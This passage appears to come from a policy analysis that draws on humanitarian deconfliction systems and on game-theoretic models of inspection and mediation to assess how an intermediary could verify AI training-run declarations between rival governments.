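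The American military made more specific changes after its aircraft destroyed an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. It loaded lists of protected sites onto aircraft before they took off, required staff to use the lists when choosing targets, and gave MSF a direct line to senior commanders. These measures address how information gets from the office that receives a notice to the person about to fire, which OCHA can't control.

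### Yemen's enormous list

In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition received far more notices than it could easily use. Chatham House puts the number of notified objects at more than 28,000, while The Century Foundation cites 64,000 for late 2018. The gap may reflect different counting methods or a later clean-up of the list. Besides hospitals and warehouses, the list included cement factories and World Heritage Sites. At times the UN also sent temporary notices for every place its staff visited, including supermarkets, restaurants and hotels.

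UN officials and armies both had reasons to let the list grow. No senior UN official wanted to remove a building that the coalition might then bomb. Some armies cite the thousands of notices they have received, whether or not they use them, as proof that they choose targets carefully. According to independent experts cited by Just Security, coalition field commanders "routinely failed to consult" the information before approving attacks.

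The size of the list also made it less reliable. An aid organisation can vouch for its own warehouse but not for a privately owned bakery or factory. If armed men are found in a few of the less reliable sites, an army has a reason to doubt the rest. Gillard recommends listing only humanitarian premises and places that aid organisations directly control. The long-standing arrangement in Gaza was limited in this way but did not protect the sites in the table, so a short list solves at best part of the problem.

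In 2022 the coalition bombed a detention facility in Yemen. Its officials defended the strike by saying nobody had notified them of the building through OCHA or the Red Cross. This was no legal defence, because a civilian building is protected whether or not it is on a list. But the excuse sounds more plausible when the list has tens of thousands of entries, because people may assume that anything left out is military.

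Lowcock gave a more favourable account of the Yemeni system in October 2018, saying it had been "largely effective" in sparing aid operations from accidental harm and that the UN could not deliver aid safely without it. He was well placed to judge, but he also ran the system, and he did not compare its results with what would have happened without it.

### Why MSF and the Red Cross send their own notices

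MSF and the International Committee of the Red Cross don't use OCHA's relay because they want to be visibly neutral and independent, and to deal directly with the armies that give them security guarantees. Chatham House explains that MSF sends coordinates only after it has contacted each side, negotiated the terms on which it will work, and obtained assurances of safety. By then it knows whom to call if something goes wrong.

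MSF also notifies every party in the area, including armed groups, which OCHA's systems have mostly left out. Groups without aircraft have less use for coordinates than for visible markings, so MSF marks its buildings with a red cross, a red crescent or its own logo. It can't always list the hospitals it supports but doesn't run, because some of their managers have refused for fear of becoming targets.

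Direct contact removes one place where a notice can get lost, but it hasn't kept MSF safe. Three of the eight strikes in Gaza hit MSF staff or their families, and the guest house hit in February 2024 had a large MSF flag hanging on it. Direct contact also takes staff and connections that a small Syrian charity may not have. Without a UN relay, such a charity may have no contact with the air force at all.

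### How little anyone has measured

These systems have been used for more than a decade, but nobody can say with confidence whether they reduce harm. Bebbington and colleagues describe the existing research as "scant". They reviewed eight official guidance documents, held group discussions with 29 people and interviewed 17 others. Most participants were aid professionals from Europe, North America or the Middle East, and few were soldiers. They also left out the separate arrangements of MSF and the Red Cross. Their study helps show how aid workers see the systems, but it wasn't designed to measure whether notices prevent attacks.

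The participants disagreed about whether the systems were meant to pass on information, provide physical protection or build trust, so they had no agreed measure of success. Nobody keeps a complete record of attacks on notified sites. Prevented attacks are even harder to count, because armies rarely announce that they called off a strike after a notification. Since failures are more visible than successes, the record probably makes notification look less effective than it is.

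People in the field also disagree about whether a relay should help to hold armies to account. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, told the Times that notification can work if well-publicised, reliable investigations follow every attack, so that attackers expect consequences. Most participants in the 2022 review thought accountability should not be a main purpose, because armies might then refuse to take part. Russia's departure soon after the Board's report supports their worry, but hospitals on the list had kept coming under attack in the years when Russia took part, which supports Egeland's view. Just Security proposes a compromise in which aid organisations report every strike to a central database, armies first investigate themselves, and outside investigators step in only if an army won't correct its own failures.

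### Receipts and protected status

The numbered receipt from OCHA's 2019 procedure would work just as well for training runs, giving a relay an independent record of each notice, as it would for US-China incident alerts. The relay should issue the receipt automatically, and the agreement should let the run start whether or not the rival replies, so that the rival can't block a run by staying silent.

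No treaty gives training runs anything like the special protection that hospitals have, though a data centre may count as a civilian building in wartime. Aid organisations could rely on the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every country has signed. Russia and Syria denied bombing hospitals or said that fighters had taken them over, but neither claimed a right to bomb a working hospital. A government that receives notice of a large training run may see the run itself as the threat, and an accurate notice could then give it more reason to interfere. The two governments would first have to agree to leave declared runs alone.

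## When suspicious parties honour an intermediary's word

An intermediary's word about a training run matters to two governments. The government whose company is training the model has to decide whether to keep to its declaration, and its rival has to decide whether to leave the run alone. The last section said the rival must first agree to do so. Game theorists have studied both decisions, mostly in the context of weapons and wars.

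### The price of cheating

The simplest model is the inspection game. Suppose a government that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if an inspector catches it, while complying brings it nothing extra. If the inspector catches a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is negative, so that complying is better, when

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 30, the inspector needs a detection rate above 25%. Catching one cheat in three would be enough.

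The required detection rate rises quickly if the government thinks the prize is decisive. If it expects a secret run to produce superintelligence, G might be 1,000. With the same penalty, the inspector would then have to catch 97% of cheats, and with G = 10,000, 99.7%. Bringing the rate back to 25% would require a penalty three times the size of the prize, and it is hard to think of a penalty that large short of war.

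A penalty also deters only if the cheat expects somebody to impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is typically reluctant to expose and act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The claim is sweeping and the institute is arguing for a position, but even moderate doubt about punishment weakens deterrence. If a cheat expects to be punished only one time in three, L falls from 30 to 10 and the required detection rate doubles to 50%.

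The formula assumes that a cheat who gets caught loses the prize. But an inspector may not report until the training run has finished, when the company already has the model. Cheating is then worth G − p × L, and detection deters it only if p is greater than G / L. If the prize is bigger than the penalty, even certain detection does not deter cheating. An inspector who needed three months to be sure about the 66-day run would report too late to keep the model from the company, however accurate the finding.

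### What an alarm is worth

Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose 5% of declared runs break the rules, and a check flags 90% of violations and 5% of honest runs. Out of 1,000 runs, the check would flag 45 of the 50 violations and 47 or 48 of the 950 honest runs. Only about 49% of the flagged runs would be violations.

If a government treated every alarm as proof, slightly more than half of its accusations would be false. That share would rise as compliance improved. If only 1% of runs broke the rules, about 15% of alarms from the same check would point to real violations.

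If a second, independent check is as accurate as the first, both would raise an alarm on about 40 of the 50 violations but on only two or three of the honest runs, so a double alarm is right about 94% of the time. If the second check finds nothing, the chance of a violation drops to about 9%. However, inspectors who wait for two alarms catch 81% of violations instead of 90%.

The checks have to be independent in practice. If half of the false alarms came from something that sets off both checks, such as an unusual but legitimate training method, an alarm from both would be correct only about 62% of the time. This favours pairing methods that fail for different reasons, such as reruns and power meters, over repeating one method.

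False alarms also make honesty less attractive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. In the inspection game, a false-alarm rate of f raises the required detection rate to (G + f × L) / (G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises it from 25% to about 29%. That is a small change, but at that false-alarm rate a country with ten honest runs a year would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each year.

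### Trusting a clean report

Most reports would be clean, and the rival has to decide whether to believe them. Suppose it would lose 10 by sabotaging a run and 1,000 from a violation it didn't stop. It should then sabotage the run if it thinks the chance of a violation is above 1%. Before the check, the chance is 5%, so it would sabotage the run. The check clears five violations along with about 900 honest runs, so a clean report lowers the chance to about 0.55%, and the rival leaves the run alone.

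If the rival thinks it would lose 10,000 from a violation, it will attack if it puts the chance of one above 0.1%. One clean report doesn't bring the chance that low, but two independent clean reports would reduce it to about 0.06%.

This calculation assumes that the intermediary reports what it finds. Suppose instead that the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the intermediary clears every run to keep the peace. The rival's estimate of the chance of a violation after a clean report then rises from 0.55% to about 1.5%, and it attacks when it would otherwise have held back, even if the intermediary is honest.

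### Why a listener may doubt a peacemaker

That suspicion is central to *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), which models how a mediator's preferences affect whether anyone believes her. One country makes a demand of another without knowing whether the other would rather fight than give in. The mediator has imperfect evidence about this, which is right 60% of the time in Kydd's main numerical example.

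A neutral mediator who wants only to prevent war has a reason to tell a country making a demand that the other country will fight, whatever her evidence shows, because the first country will then demand less and war will be less likely. That country knows this and ignores her. It would believe a mediator who partly shares its interests, since she would also tell it when it could safely demand more. But she can't be too biased, or she would encourage large demands even when they were reckless.

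Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, an envoy from Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, persuaded Slobodan Milošević to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by then, which could also explain why Milošević agreed, so the comparison doesn't test Kydd's argument.

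Kydd's model is about willingness to fight, but the same problem could affect an agency that checks training runs. If its staff care mainly about preventing a war, they have a reason to clear a doubtful run. Beijing would be more likely to believe a Chinese inspector who said an American run was clean, because the inspector would not want to protect an American company. This supports using paired inspectors, as in MIRI's later draft treaty, or devices that follow a fixed rule.

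A credible mediator can also raise the risk of war. A country that was prepared to make a large concession may demand more if it believes the mediator's report that its opponent is weak.

### When a go-between adds nothing

Kydd's mediator has evidence of her own. According to Fey and Ramsay (2010), Kydd's later 2006 work on mediation also gives the mediator independent knowledge. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, they ask what happens if she knows only what the two sides tell her.

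In their example, two countries dispute territory worth 1. The first would win a war 40% of the time (a figure added here), and fighting would cost it 0.1. Fighting would cost the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which.

The first country could demand 0.5 of the territory, which the second would always accept, or 0.9, which the second would accept only if its costs were high. A refusal means war, which is worth 0.3 to the first country. The larger demand has a 50% chance of being refused, so it gives the first country 0.6 on average. This is more than the 0.5 it would get from the smaller demand, so it takes the risk of war.

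A mediator who knew the second country's costs could prevent this, but one who has to ask will not get an honest answer. The second country keeps 0.1 of the territory if it admits to high costs and 0.5 if it claims low costs, so it has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to its opponent. It might be honest with a mediator who would never pass the information on, but then the first country learns nothing.

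Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of negotiations, two sides can achieve by talking directly anything they could achieve through a mediator, whatever her bias and however many private meetings she holds. The proof requires that any secret a country holds is about its own costs or resolve, that each side can always refuse a settlement, and that the mediator can't offer rewards or threats.

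Fey and Ramsay offer suggestive evidence from real disputes. They cite a study by Savun that used mediators' diplomatic, trade and alliance ties as a measure of how much they knew. It estimated a 1.4% chance of success for mediators with no independent information and 39.7% for those with the most. But those ties also give a mediator influence, so information may not explain the whole difference. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 crises and found that mediators who mainly carried messages had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

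An experiment with 212 students, who played Ecuador and Peru in a border dispute, gave a more mixed result. Pairs with a mediator who could only pass on information reached agreement more often than pairs with no mediator. But only mediators who could also reward and punish the players improved the players' payoffs or shortened the crisis. Fey and Ramsay count these results as support for their theory, although the higher rate of agreement fits it less well.

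Fey and Ramsay's result implies that a relay adds no credibility to a government's assurances about what it intends to do with its finished model, because nobody else can observe those intentions. They explicitly exempt organisations that monitor behaviour the other side can't see. An intermediary that reads power meters or reruns part of a training run has evidence beyond what the company chose to tell it.

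### A mediator who blurs the picture

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reach a more favourable conclusion about mediators who have no evidence of their own. In their model, each side's secret is its own strength. A country's prospects in a war depend on its opponent's strength, but not on how much its opponent would mind the losses, so hiding an opponent's weakness can change what a strong country is willing to accept.

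Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1, and a war would shrink it to 0.7. Each country is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a war, a strong country takes all 0.7 from a weak one, while two equally strong or equally weak countries get 0.35 each. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.525 from war, so it refuses an equal split, which would give it 0.5. If it knows its opponent is weak, it demands 0.7.

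The mediator asks each country in private how strong it is. If both say they are weak, she proposes an equal split. If both say they are strong, she proposes an equal split half the time and otherwise walks away, which means war. If only one claims to be strong, she usually proposes 0.7 for that country and 0.3 for the other, but 37.5% of the time she proposes an equal split.

A strong country offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The odds are 4 to 3 that it is strong, which makes war worth exactly 0.5, the same as the split, so the country may as well accept. A weak country has no reason to exaggerate its strength, because the mediator might walk away and leave it to fight a strong opponent. If both countries are honest and accept the proposals, war breaks out in 12.5% of cases. The lowest rate they could achieve by telling each other the truth directly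 is 20%.

The mediator has to keep what she hears confidential. She also has to be willing to walk away, even when this causes a war she might have prevented. Hörner and colleagues concede that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. An office that two governments created to prevent a crisis over AI might find it very hard to abandon them during one.

Governments want to know both kinds of secret about a rival's AI. A model's capabilities are a form of strength, so a confidential intermediary could help by not revealing how far behind one side is. MIRI's later draft would rule this out by giving both governments everything its technical body learns. A government's willingness to go to war over a training run is a form of resolve, so Fey and Ramsay's result applies to it.

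The mediator's method matters too. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who meets each party privately and repeatedly, gradually helping it discover what a settlement is worth to it. They find that this always leads to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. The result depends heavily on the assumption that parties don't fully know their own interests at the start. That assumption may be realistic for governments that are still deciding what they fear from AI.

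### The mediator in the laboratory

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a simplified version of the model by Hörner and colleagues. Pairs of people negotiated over a resource, each knowing only their own strength. They could say they were strong, say they were weak, or stay silent. In one version, they sent these messages to each other and then made their demands. In another, they sent them to a computer that followed the theoretically best mediation plan, which the experimenters had explained to everyone. In a third, a human participant was the mediator.

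As the theory had predicted, people were significantly more honest with the computer than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness. The theory had also predicted that they would reach peaceful agreements more often, but they did not.

One reason, shown in the numerical example above, is that a strong country is only just willing to accept an equal split, so a little dishonesty can make the plan fail. Suppose 10% of weak countries falsely claim to be strong. The chance that an equal split comes from a strong opponent drops from 57.1% to 56.3%, and the value of war rises from 0.5, the same as an equal split, to 0.503. Strong countries gain almost nothing by refusing equal splits, but if they all refuse, the risk of war rises from 12.5% to about 47%.

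In the experiment, people rejected proposals less often than this logic predicts, but often enough to cancel the benefit of mediation. Casella and colleagues also note that the plan allows several patterns of behaviour, some much less peaceful than others, and that people lost very little by departing from the best strategy. Governments have more at stake and more time to think, so they might do better. Still, an agreement over training runs shouldn't depend on everyone following a finely balanced strategy.

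Another experiment raises a doubt about Kydd's argument. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, had an informed third party send a public message to two players in a conflict. The players became more aggressive after a hawkish message and less aggressive after a dovish one, largely regardless of what the third party stood to gain. If officials react the same way, they may believe a peacemaker more than Kydd expects, but they may also overreact to an alarm from a source they ought to distrust.

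### Seeing enough without seeing too much

An intermediary with its own evidence avoids Fey and Ramsay's problem, but getting that evidence is difficult. Coe and Vaynman argue that this difficulty is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state could secretly arm, and the other can monitor it, attack it, arm in response, or reward it for restraint. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter secret arming. But monitoring also reveals things that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal, so the other state refuses to be monitored.

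Sometimes the least monitoring that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, and then no deal is possible. Without this conflict, according to the model, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could have gained without a deal, and the deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race.

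That conclusion depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that one state can't arm very much before the other has time to respond. The assumption may not hold for AI. If one training run could produce a decisive model in 66 days, the other state might learn of it too late to respond, even with excellent monitoring.

Their historical cases support the basic argument. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security service that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how he was protected to an American government that was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had the weapons. In terms of the earlier calculation, a refusal to admit inspectors is a signal with a high false-alarm rate.

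Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Verifying a limit would have required inspections inside those factories, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few military supplies it had.

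Governments could probably limit the number of very large data centres, which are visible from outside, with little more than satellites. Checking a limit on what the chips compute requires access to the building that holds the company's most valuable secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to restrain military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian uses. This applies strongly to AI, since a company can use the same cluster to serve customers or to train a model that a rival fears.

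The conflict between verification and secrecy can become more or less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 INF treaty allowed more limited ones. A sensor at one missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

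In a recent book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to agree to light monitoring, while those that had expected deception risk a deal with intensive checks.

### When an information barrier is enough

The missile sensor was an information barrier, and a mutually trusted data centre would be another. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party that revealed only whether a state was complying would in principle eliminate the conflict, provided that both sides trusted it and neither could spy through it. Carnegie and Carson make a similar argument for giving sensitive intelligence to an organisation that keeps secrets.

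For AI, an information barrier would best protect a model's design. It would do less to protect the training site from sabotage, because a passing result confirms the place and dates in the notice. The intermediary could reduce this risk by issuing one monthly report on all of a country's declared runs together.

An information barrier also works only where the two sides have installed one. A prize of 1,000 requires a 97% chance of catching a cheat. If 5% of a declared run were falsified, the sampling formula for reruns gives that chance with about 69 checks, only nine more than the 60 needed for 95%. But a cheat could use a hidden data centre instead. If inspectors had only a 40% chance of finding it, the penalty would have to be one and a half times the prize to deter cheating. Raising that chance might require searches of military bases and other sensitive places, where transparency and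 security conflict most.

An honest company could still lose its secrets after a false alarm. If the device reports a failure, the rival will want to know why, and the company may have to open its records to clear itself. If a single check raises false alarms on 5% of honest runs, one honest run in 20 would create this risk. Running a second, independent check with the same false alarm rate behind the same barrier, before anyone makes an accusation, would reduce that to one in 400.
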